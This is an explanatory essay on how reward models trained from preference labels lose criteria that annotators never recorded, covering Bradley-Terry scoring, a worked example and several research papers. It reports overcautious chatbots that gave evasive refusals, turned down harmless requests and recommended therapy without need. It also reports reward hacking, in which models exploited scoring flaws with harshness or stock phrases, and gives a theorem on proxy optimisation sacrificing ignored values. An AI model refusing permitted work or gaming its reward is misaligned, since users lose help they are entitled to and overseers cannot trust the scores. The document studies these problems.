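# What reward models lose when feedback records one reason for a multidimensional judgment

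## How a judgment on many criteria becomes a label with one reason

AI developers train chatbots partly on feedback about their responses. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The pick usually depends on several criteria, such as accuracy, safety and tone, but the developer often keeps only the pick, and sometimes the pick with a single reason.

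Developers use these records to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use the scores to train the chatbot. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun divide RLHF into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers first teach a language model to imitate good responses, then fit a reward model to comparisons between responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. They use comparisons because most people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, and because questions of safety and tone rarely have one correct answer.

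### Scores from comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. To connect that number with the annotators' picks they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

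The log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two scores. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, calls this formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, annotators should pick A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the picks in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual pick. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same figures, since only the difference matters.

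Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, they train the chatbot to raise its expected score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They include the penalty because a chatbot trained strongly to score well tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In rejection sampling, they generate several responses to each request, keep those with the highest scores, and train the chatbot on them. Both methods move the chatbot towards whatever the score rewards, so a criterion that the score ignores has no direct effect on training.

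### The judgment behind the pick

The annotator's reasons appear nowhere in the Bradley-Terry formula. To bring them in, suppose that K criteria matter, and let d₁, …, d_K stand for how much better response A is than response B on each of them, with a negative number where A is worse. Give each criterion a weight w₁, …, w_K. The usual assumption is that

r(A) − r(B) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K.

Suppose that, of two answers to a question about the dose of a medicine, answer A is 2 points more accurate than B and half a point better in tone, but leaves out a warning and so is 1 point less safe. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy, 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for tone, the difference in reward is 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6, and annotators should prefer A about 65% of the time. In a second pair, the answers are equally accurate, but A is half a point better on both safety and tone. The difference is 0.4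 + 0.2, which is again 0.6, so annotators should prefer A at the same rate. Choosing A gets the same label in both pairs, although only in the first does it mean accepting a safety defect for the sake of accuracy.

The weighted sum is an assumption about how people judge. Liu and colleagues introduce this linear form as a structure that the analyst imposes to make the estimation concrete. It implies that enough accuracy can make up for any lack of safety, which is false of an annotator who rejects every dangerous answer, however accurate it is. Some systems don't allow this trade-off. GLiGuard, a small safety classifier that Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) describe in *GLiGuard*, labels a text unsafe if its general safety check fails or if it detects any one specific kind of harm, regardless of the results for the other kinds.

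The weights can also change from one question to the next. VL-MDR, a reward model for questions about images (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning What Matters*), keeps the weighted sum but computes new weights for each question and gives zero weight to all but three of its 21 criteria. A single score may not exist at all. The classical justification for one is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which requires preferences to be complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that annotators' preferences satisfy essentially none of these conditions, because they drift during labelling, shift with the framing of the question, and have many dimensions to begin with. The weighted sum is still useful because it makes the loss easy to state. A learner that cannot recover the criteria even when the sum holds exactly is unlikely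 to recover them from messier judgments.

### Four kinds of record

The simplest record is an overall label, which marks one response as better, or a single response as acceptable, without a reason. Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two AI models, collects such votes and allows ties. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on many chatbots collect judgments of a single response. Lambert notes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even when annotators grade the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, developers have reduced the answer to a win or loss before training. In the medicine example, the 2, the −1 and the 0.5 would be lost, and only "A" would be recorded.

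Some data sets record a reason along with the overall label. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to grade each comparison on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other, and to justify the grade briefly in writing. The published set has 40,476 comparisons. The instructions told annotators to consider several criteria. On programming tasks, for example, these included code comments and style in addition to the standard guidelines. A brief justification can cover at most one or two of these criteria, and the grade doesn't record any of them.

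When cleaning that data, Wang and colleagues keep the three grades that agree best and discard the comparison if even these differ by more than two steps. They reason that the task was then too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. But annotators would also disagree in this way if one put accuracy first and another put safety first. The filter may therefore remove some of the comparisons in which an unrecorded criterion made the most difference.

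A different loss occurs when the developer asks about only one criterion. The best-known case is the data behind an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate datasets. For one, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful response. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. According to an audit of the data, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), the workers judging harm were told to consider no other factor, while those judging helpfulness were told to weigh quality, comprehensiveness and factual accuracy. "Helpful" therefore already combines several criteria, while "harmful" is close to a single one, though the workers received no definition of it. Nobody asked which of two helpful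 responses was safer, so that judgment is missing for a reason unrelated to the responses themselves.

DeepMind took the idea further with its dialogue agent Sparrow, also from 2022. It broke good conduct down into plain-language rules and asked raters about each rule separately, while also collecting ordinary preference judgments between responses. It trained reward models that take a rule as an input, so each score refers to one named rule. A rating on one rule still doesn't show whether the response follows the others, unless a rater judges those too.

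The remaining kind of record comes from safety work, where an annotator chooses one harm category from a list. The data for the classifier GLiGuard is an example. Zaratiana and colleagues took texts from WildGuardTrain, an existing data set that already labeled each text safe or unsafe. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, assign each unsafe text one of 14 categories, including violence and weapons, privacy violation, misinformation and self-harm. Safe texts were labeled "benign" by default. The classifier's design allows for several harms in the same text, and training applies a separate yes-or-no loss to every category, but the annotation marks only one category "yes" even if the text contains two or three harms.

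Annotators do find more than one reason when the form allows it. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety data set in which a text may belong to several categories. One of its sample conversations, about sending a bomb through the post, is labelled as both illegal weapons and criminal planning. A form with a single slot would have forced the annotator to drop one label. Under the guidelines, however, annotators should select the "minimum set" of categories and avoid overlaps where possible, though they may choose three or four if the text requires them. A category missing from an AEGIS2.0 record may therefore mean that the harm was absent, or that the annotator thought another label covered it.

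How much this matters depends partly on how one measures it, because a model that names a single harm can score well on one half of a benchmark and poorly on the other. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, compared their own classifier, which often lists several violated categories, with Meta's Llama Guard 3, which mostly names one. For chatbot responses, Llama Guard 3 matched the reference list exactly 87.2% of the time, slightly more often than their classifier's 86.7%. For users' prompts, it did so only 72.0% of the time, against 80.9%.

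VL-MDR falls between these kinds of record. Chen and colleagues had three AI judges name the three most relevant of the 21 criteria for each image and question, kept the cases in which the judges agreed, and then had them compare the two responses on those three criteria and overall. After further checks for agreement, about 321,000 of 414,000 comparisons remained. The data records no preference on the other 18 criteria. Training skips these blanks when it teaches the model to rank responses, but counts them as irrelevant when it teaches the model which criteria apply to a question. Because the judges always name three criteria, the labels leave out two when a question involves five and include two irrelevant ones when it involves only one. However, the judges choose the criteria from the image and question alone, so the choice cannot depend on which response won or why.

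The recording rule is the probability that each criterion is the one recorded, given all the criteria that apply. For the Anthropic data, the developers set this rule. When an annotator writes a justification or chooses a single harm category, the rule depends on the annotator's habits. The annotator has seen the responses and may name what was most striking, most serious or easiest to put into words.

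### What unlimited data would and would not reveal

The statistical concept of identifiability helps determine whether a missing criterion can be recovered. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data fixes it uniquely, so that someone with unlimited data could work it out. Differences between Bradley-Terry scores are identifiable. If annotators pick A over B 73% of the time, the scores differ by about 1. The scores themselves are not identifiable, because scores of 2 and 1 predict the same picks as 12 and 11. The weights on different criteria can also be unidentifiable. Suppose that in every pair the more accurate response is also more polite, by the same margin. Weights of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for tone then predict the same picks as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. More pairs of this kind would not separate the two sets of weights, but a few in which the more accurate response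 is ruder would help. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that comparisons can identify only those directions in the weights that change the difference in reward.

A method is consistent if its result approaches the right answer as the data grow. For example, the share of heads approaches a coin's true chance of landing heads as the number of tosses grows. No method can be consistent for a quantity that is not identifiable, because two different values of the quantity would produce the same data and the method would have to give both answers. Even when a quantity is identifiable, a popular method for estimating it can be wrong however much data it gets.

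How often annotators name a reason can differ from how often it influences their picks. Suppose safety influences 40% of all picks, and annotators name it in half of those. An analyst who counts the named reasons will conclude that safety influences 20% of picks, and more data will make that wrong figure more precise. If the analyst knows that annotators name safety in half of the picks it influences, doubling the count gives a consistent estimate of 40%. Without that knowledge, the analyst can't distinguish this case from one in which safety influences 20% of picks and is named every time.

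In this case, whether a learner can recover the criteria that nobody recorded depends on information from outside the count. The overall labels might supply it, since a criterion that nobody named may still have influenced the annotators' choices. Knowledge of the recording rule might also supply it, with corrections like those statisticians developed for partial labels (sets of candidates with one true member) and complementary labels (which name an incorrect class). Perhaps the choice to name one reason is itself evidence about the reasons left out. Or the label may never have contained the rest, in which case only new questions to the annotators would help.

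## What a reward model learns when unrecorded criteria are treated as absent

A record with one reason leaves the other criteria blank, and the developer has to decide what the blanks mean. The easiest choice is to read them as "no". A response marked as inaccurate then counts as safe because the annotator did not also mark it as unsafe. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, call this choice "assume negative" and describe it as perhaps the most common way of handling data in which every known label is positive. GLiGuard's training data is handled in the same way, so a text labeled with one harm category counts as free of the other 13.

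### An example with 1,000 responses

In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 1,000 responses. Of these, 300 contain only a factual error, 100 only harmful advice, 100 both and 500 neither. Annotators notice every fault but can record only one per response. When both are present, they record the error 80% of the time, perhaps because an error is easier to point to. The developer receives 380 records of an error (300 + 80), 120 of harm (100 + 20) and 500 clean records.

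A developer who reads the blanks as "no" will conclude that 12% of the responses contain harmful advice, when 20% do. The figure for errors is nearly right, at 38% instead of 40%. All the unrecorded harm is in responses that also contain an error. Of the 400 responses with errors, 100 (25%) contain harmful advice, but the annotators recorded harm in only 20 (5%). In the 600 responses without an error, they recorded all 100 cases of harm (16.7%). Harmful advice is therefore more common in inaccurate responses than in accurate ones, but the developer will conclude the opposite.

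Suppose the right penalty is 1 for an error and 3 for harmful advice, so a response with both should get 4. The developer trains a reward model to predict the recorded fault from the text, and gives each response the expected penalty based on that prediction. Assume unlimited data and a model that can recognise both faults perfectly. The model's best prediction is then how often annotators recorded each fault for that kind of response. For a response with both faults, this is "error" with probability 0.8 and "harm" with probability 0.2, so the penalty is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. For a response with harmful advice alone, annotators always recorded harm, so the penalty is 3.

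| Faults in the response | Number | True penalty | Learned penalty | Learned penalty after dividing harm by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error only | 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm only | 100 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 100 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Adding a factual error to harmful advice raises the reward by 1.6, when it should lower it by 1. If these penalties are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the reward model predicts that annotators would prefer the version with the extra error 83% of the time, but the true figure is 27%. Adding harmful advice to an inaccurate response lowers the reward by only 0.4 instead of 3. Training would favour adding the advice whenever it raised the reward by more than 0.4 on some other criterion, such as seeming direct.

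The reversal does not depend on the figure of 80%. If annotators record the error with probability q, the learned penalty for both faults is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q, which is below 3 for any q above zero. If annotators chose between the two faults at random, the penalty would be 2. If they always recorded the more serious fault, the penalty would be 3 and the reversal would disappear, but an error in a harmful response would add no penalty. The learned penalty is an average of the two separate penalties, so it cannot reach their sum of 4.

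How much harm this does depends on which responses the chatbot can produce. A response with no faults still scores best, so training won't push a chatbot that can always write one to combine faults. The problem arises when every candidate is harmful. Suppose a developer uses rejection sampling on a medical question, and all the sampled answers recommend a dangerous treatment. The developer would keep an answer that also got a fact wrong, and train the chatbot on it.

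### Why simple repairs fail

The annotators recorded 120 of the 200 cases of harm, a rate of 0.6. A developer who learned this rate, perhaps by auditing a random subset, could divide the recorded share by it and get the correct share, 12% / 0.6 = 20%. But 0.6 is an average, because the annotators recorded harm every time it occurred alone and 20% of the time when there was also an error.

Dividing the reward model's harm predictions by 0.6 therefore makes the reversal larger. For harmful advice alone, the predicted harm rises from 1 to 1.67, and the penalty from 3 to 5. For a response with both faults, the predicted harm rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and the penalty from 1.4 to 1.8. The undeserved advantage of the response with both faults grows from 1.6 to 3.2. The estimated share of harm among responses with errors is still 8.3%, a third of the true figure. The formal corrections are based on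 the idea of dividing each prediction by the recording rate for its own case, which would restore the penalties of 3 and 4. To do this, the developer would have to know how the rate for one fault depends on the presence of the other.

Another option is to skip the blanks in training. In the example, only the 500 clean responses would then be confirmed as harmless. Among the responses with an error, 20 would be marked as harmful and none as harmless. A reward model could fit every record by treating all responses with an error as harmful, and a plain factual error might then get a penalty of 4. Cole and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the data contain no confirmed negatives and a model that answers "yes" to every label gets a perfect training score.

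To measure how much assuming absence hurts a classifier, Cole and colleagues took four fully labelled photograph collections, kept one true label per image at random, and treated all other labels as absent. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 possible labels, mean average precision (a score out of 100 for ranking true labels above false ones) fell from 75.8 with full labels to 64.1. A classifier trained on the same single labels plus every true negative reached 70.5. By this comparison, a little over half of the loss came from treating objects in the picture as absent, and the rest from having fewer positive examples. The false negatives did this damage even though most of the unrecorded labels really were negative. The loss was 11.7 points when the researchers trained the whole network, but 7.7 when they trained only a final layer on fixed features. They suggest that wrong labels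 do more damage when they can also distort the features, which is a concern for a reward model built by retraining a whole language model.

These results come from labels chosen at random, which isn't how human annotators choose. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer familiar categories or overlook small objects. Annotators could similarly overlook a rare but serious harm in a long response. With random selection, some of their other training methods recovered much of the lost performance on COCO, reaching about 69, but the experiments don't test whether those methods would do so when annotators systematically overlook the same label.

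### What optimisation does to a missing criterion

In the example, harm still affects the reward, but a criterion can also be missing altogether because the developer never asked about it or the annotators never considered it. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, point out that a learner cannot in general recover a factor that the human labelers ignore. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions training makes performance on the missing criterion worse, and that this loss eventually outweighs any gain on the other criteria.

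The state of the world, s, has L attributes, all of which a person values. The person's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state is attainable if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. A machine changes the state step by step to increase a proxy utility, which rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. The machine is assumed to be competent, meaning that over time the proxy utility either approaches its highest attainable value or grows without limit.

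They first prove that if this process settles on a state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If an ignored attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions that guarantee one. For any level of utility u, however low, if the minimum of an ignored attribute is low enough, optimising the proxy will eventually push the person's utility to u or below, regardless of the starting state or the machine's algorithm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this guarantee holds for all incomplete proxies exactly when, for every u, the set of attainable states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed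 and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

Compactness ensures that, among the states with utility of at least u, there is one with the highest proxy score. If the ignored attribute's minimum is low enough, the machine can still reduce that attribute from there and push the proxy score higher. Any state with this higher score must have utility below u. Diminishing returns are one way to ensure compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resource used on it. Compactness holds if utility and constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, an extra unit of an attribute always requires at least some fixed positive amount of resources, and sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows.

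Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Utility ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the system optimises.

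The same formulas show why it matters how low an attribute can fall. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Maximising the sum of revenue and engagement quality would take both to about 7.1 and leave the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. That is a loss only if the starting total was higher than 14.1. The theorem guarantees a loss from every starting point only when an ignored attribute can become very bad. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) restated the result, roughly, as that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

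The NeurIPS meta-review also recorded doubts about whether the result applies to current real-world systems. Whether it applies to reward models depends on whether the criteria compete. Safety and helpfulness often do, because the details that make an answer useful can also make it dangerous. But a chatbot can usually improve in accuracy or politeness without getting worse at the other. Developers also stop training at some point and penalise drift from the starting model, so a real chatbot may never get near the limit the theorem describes.

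A reward that leaves nothing out can still lead to severe failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward to something useful only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the intermediate step earns an average of M/20, which is more than the average from pursuing the goal, so the optimal agent never moves on. The reward in the 1,000-response example has a similar flaw, since it includes both faults but gives their combination the wrong value.

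### Proposed remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider three remedies, also assuming that utility is concave and the constraint convex. One is to require the machine to keep every ignored attribute at its starting value. If the proxy then assigns the remaining attributes the same value as the person does, any increase in the proxy is also an increase in the person's utility. The remedy is hard to apply because the set of ignored attributes is large and perhaps unknown. The penalty for drift in RLHF is a crude substitute, because it discourages good changes along with bad ones.

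Another remedy is for the person to watch the results and regularly update the proxy, or switch the machine off. This guarantees nothing if the machine may waste resources, because it could destroy much of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume a machine that gives up an ignored attribute only to increase one that the proxy counts. Under this assumption, if the person always puts the most sensitive attributes into the proxy, small improvements in the proxy also improve utility. The person must replace the proxy before the state has changed much, so the machine must work slowly compared with human reactions. In the content example, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so the person would keep choosing whichever attributes were currently scarcest.

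Either remedy alone improves on the starting state but may not reach the best attainable one. Combining them does reach it. At each update, the person includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the machine holds all the others fixed, so resources move from where they matter least to where they matter most.

Some developers update their reward models regularly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how Anthropic collected comparisons of its newest chatbots' responses and retrained both the reward model and the chatbot roughly every week. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, workers preferred the chatbot trained partly on these newer comparisons. But all 22,000 comparisons from the weekly cycle were about helpfulness. They kept the reward model accurate as responses improved but did not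 add a criterion, whereas the theoretical remedy depends on changing which criteria count.

### Evasive answers from labels about harm alone

The same Anthropic project collected separate data sets for helpfulness and harm. Reward models trained on only one set did far worse on the other than random guessing, which would have been right about half the time. This happened because the more helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one, so the models had in effect learned a wrong preference about the criterion missing from their labels. Training on a mixture of both data sets largely solved the problem, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions.

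The mixture did not fully solve the problem for the chatbots trained on these scores. At an earlier stage of the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. To score very well on a harmful request, a chatbot probably only had to recognise it and reply with something like "I can't answer that." The workers had also chosen the more harmful response at every turn, which made their conversations progressively worse, so the data contained few examples of good replies to harmful requests, such as explanations of the danger. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help only partly solved the problem.

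Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced the evasiveness in *Constitutional AI* to the instruction to judge harm alone, which probably produced a lot of data favouring evasive answers. For new tests of the finished chatbots, the researchers told workers to prefer the more open and thoughtful of two responses that were about equally harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness ratings of the earlier kind of chatbot fell in the later stages of its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which workers would not have penalised under the old instruction.

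They also replaced the human labels for harm with judgments by an AI model, which compared responses according to short written principles. Evasion was no longer an easy way to score well, and the resulting chatbot was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections. With too much training, however, it learned other easy ways to score well: it became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

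Kim and Kumar (2026) write in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety training still often makes models refuse harmless requests. They include harmless prompts in training so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples from SafeLM, a language model trained for safety. It declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, which it called inappropriate, and it refused to design a diaper advertisement because the request involved children's products. Such refusals may have causes other than harm-only labels, but a reward that checks only for harm would do nothing to discourage them.

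OpenAI's earlier safety training rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the reward OpenAI used instead for GPT-5. Separate reward models score each response from 0 to 1 for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, and the reward is h × s. A detailed but dangerous answer gets no reward because s is 0, and a bare refusal gets little because h is low. A refusal that gives a reason and offers a safe alternative can still get a high reward, since h also covers indirect help.

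Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%, and the rest were ties. In automated grading, the new model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think these were less severe. The new training also used different example responses, so the formula may not account for all of the improvement. The formula avoids the reversal in the 1,000-response example, because adding a fault cannot raise the reward as long as it raises neither score. But it requires both scores for every response, even when an annotator would have recorded only one fault.

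## The view that overall comparisons already contain the missing criteria

Developers could avoid blanks by not asking for reasons. On this view, they should collect as many overall comparisons as they can afford, because an annotator who picks the better response has already weighed every criterion they noticed. In the 1,000-response example, where the right penalties were 1 for an error and 3 for harmful advice, annotators would prefer a faultless response to one with an error 73% of the time, and to one with harmful advice 95% of the time. A reward model fitted to comparisons among all the responses would also learn the right combined penalty for a response with both faults, without the reversal that the recorded reasons produced.

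What people say they value may also be a poor guide to what they choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyses PRISM, a public data set in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. When people said that an attribute mattered to them, they tended to prefer the models that other people considered good at it. They showed no such preference for individual responses whose text measured higher on that attribute. The ratings at least reflect the concrete features that earned them, but a developer who relied on stated priorities would learn little about those features.

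### When choices reveal the weights

Suppose that only accuracy and safety matter, with weights w₁ and w₂. In one pair, response A is 2 points more accurate than B and 1 point less safe, and annotators pick it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means 2w₁ − w₂ = 0.4. In another pair, A is 1 point more accurate and 2 points less safe, and annotators pick it 27% of the time, so w₁ − 2w₂ = −1. The only solution is w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.8. Safety therefore counts for a third more than accuracy, and finding this out did not require annotators to give reasons.

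This works because the two pairs trade accuracy against safety in different proportions. Pairs in which the criteria always move together, as accuracy and politeness did in the earlier example, determine only the sum of the weights. Pairs with a fixed trade-off are also insufficient. A pair in which A is 4 points more accurate and 2 points less safe gives 4w₁ − 2w₂ = 0.8, which is the 60% equation doubled and so adds no information. The criteria must vary separately enough that the differences between responses point in as many independent directions as there are criteria. Equivalently, if dᵢ is the difference on criterion i, the matrix of average products dᵢdⱼ must be invertible.

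Even when the weights are identifiable, they are hard to estimate if the criteria almost always move together. If the differences on two criteria have a correlation of ρ, separating their weights takes roughly 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many comparisons as it would with no correlation. This is about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as many at 0.99.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state a more general version of the condition, which they call latent positivity and which requires that every combination of the features that affect the reward have some chance of appearing in the data. Real data may not satisfy this. For example, questions about work tend to get formal answers, so a developer may have few informal answers from which to learn whether people asking about work mind an informal tone.

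Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also describe a problem that more varied responses would not solve. On many sites, the people who judge the answers also write the questions. Medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. A reward model trained on their choices could score jargon too highly for everyone else. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require that the texts a person judges be unrelated to that person's preferences, once the analyst has accounted for relevant differences between people.

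Developers can reduce the correlation between criteria by choosing which pairs to show annotators. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) develop algorithms that sample sets of answers for annotators to judge, with probabilities based on how much information the judgments of each set should provide. However, developers can only separate criteria they can measure.

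The equations above had the same advantage because they treated the differences in accuracy and safety as known. With only overall labels, the developer has the two texts and a record of which one was preferred, and must work out both the criteria and their weights.

### Several reward directions from one kind of label

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Decomposed Reward Models, a method for recovering separate criteria from overall comparisons. The method starts from a language model's embedding of a request and response, a list of numbers that summarises the text. An ordinary reward model multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it scores every response along a single direction in the space of embeddings, whereas Luo and colleagues look for many directions.

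For each of 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, they subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the preferred one to get a difference z. They apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix Σ, the average of zzᵀ. An embedding of 2,048 numbers yields 2,048 directions, and they use the top 100, each as a small reward model. The analysis does not determine which end of a direction is the good one, so they consider both.

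To adapt the system to a new user, they take a few of that user's comparisons and compute the average Bradley-Terry loss Lᵢ of each direction i. The direction then gets the weight

kᵢ = e^(−Lᵢ) / (e^(−L₁) + e^(−L₂) + … + e^(−L₁₀₀)).

Directions that predict the user's picks well count for more, and the language model needs no further training.

In the tests, Luo and colleagues treated each criterion as a user. One benchmark, RPR, covers five criteria, including humour and scientific rigour, and the method received 5 labelled comparisons for each. The other, RewardBench, has categories for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, and the method received 15 comparisons for each. They also tried 100 random directions, weighted in the same way. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method predicted correctly. For random directions, it gives the result for the better of two kinds.

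| Source of embeddings | Benchmark | Single score | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Gemma-2B reward model | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |

Principal components did best in every row, but with the smaller model random directions achieved about 70% of the gain. Much of the improvement therefore came from the few extra comparisons, which were about a named criterion. Someone had to judge which of two responses was funnier before the method could find a direction for humour. On safety, the larger model did slightly worse with principal components (88.5%) than with its single score (89.1%).

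The overall labels may also contribute little to the directions. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses turns z into −z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged. Apart from the effect of centring the data, the directions therefore show how responses differ, but not which differences annotators liked. The embeddings in the table came from existing reward models, so annotators' preferences had already shaped them. But the method also outperformed a single score by 7 points on RewardBench and 5 on RPR when the embeddings came from an ordinary chatbot model.

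Luo and colleagues justify using principal components with an approximation. They centre the differences so that their average is zero, and argue that the weights w of a reward model with a penalty λ on large weights must then satisfy cΣw = 2λw, which has the form of a principal component equation. But c is −1/4 and Σ has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. Centring has removed the average difference between preferred and rejected responses, which is the main information in overall labels, so the case for the method has to rest on the experiments.

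The directions also do not match criteria one to one. With the Gemma-2B model, one of the 100 directions was the best for humour (96%) and tied for best for user-friendliness (80%), and another was the best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues did not interpret the directions by hand, and they warn that a direction could capture a harmful preference. Overall comparisons are not enough to identify which directions are the real criteria, because a rotated set of axes can represent the same rewards.

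### Combining overall labels with criterion scores

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the overall comparisons but add a smaller set of responses with scores on named criteria such as correctness and verbosity. They train one language model with two output layers, called heads. One head gives an overall score and learns from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry loss. The other scores the response on each criterion and learns by minimising squared error. The two data sets need not contain the same responses.

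They prove that, once both heads have reached their best values,

average criterion score ≥ c × overall score − ε,

where c and ε are constants that do not depend on the response. They assume that the embeddings are bounded and vary in every direction in both data sets, which is the condition of separate variation applied to embeddings. They also assume that criterion scores are, in total, positively related to the overall preference.

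The result only weakly supports using overall labels. It sets no minimum for any single criterion. With five criteria, the average can be 3 even when the safety score is 0, if the other four average 3.75. The embeddings are also bounded, so a large enough ε always satisfies the inequality, and the guarantee is useful only when ε is small.

They also prove that if the same underlying embeddings are right for both tasks, then with enough data each head has a lower expected squared error when the two train together than when it trains alone. This is because both data sets provide information about the shared embeddings.

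The experiments mostly support this view. With 40,000 overall comparisons and 20,000 human-scored samples, joint training raised the score of a Gemma model's overall head on RewardBench from 64.2 to 71.0. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it raised the criterion head's score from 66.0 to 79.9. In another comparison, a version of the Mistral model scored 89.0, slightly higher than the 88.8 scored by a model ten times its size trained on the same criterion scores. But with a larger data set, the Mistral criterion head's score on hard chat questions fell from 65.1 to 61.0.

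Zhang and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots. With the ordinary reward model, the quality of responses rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. With joint training, both kept rising. But they measured quality with another reward model trained on overall preferences, so they could have missed damage to a criterion that such preferences fail to capture.

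Overall comparisons thus made scarce criterion scores much more useful, which is a good reason to collect many comparisons. But adding the criterion scores also improved the overall head, even when it already had 400,000 comparisons, so in practice it had not learned everything from the comparisons that it could learn from the scores.

### Criteria inside trained reward models

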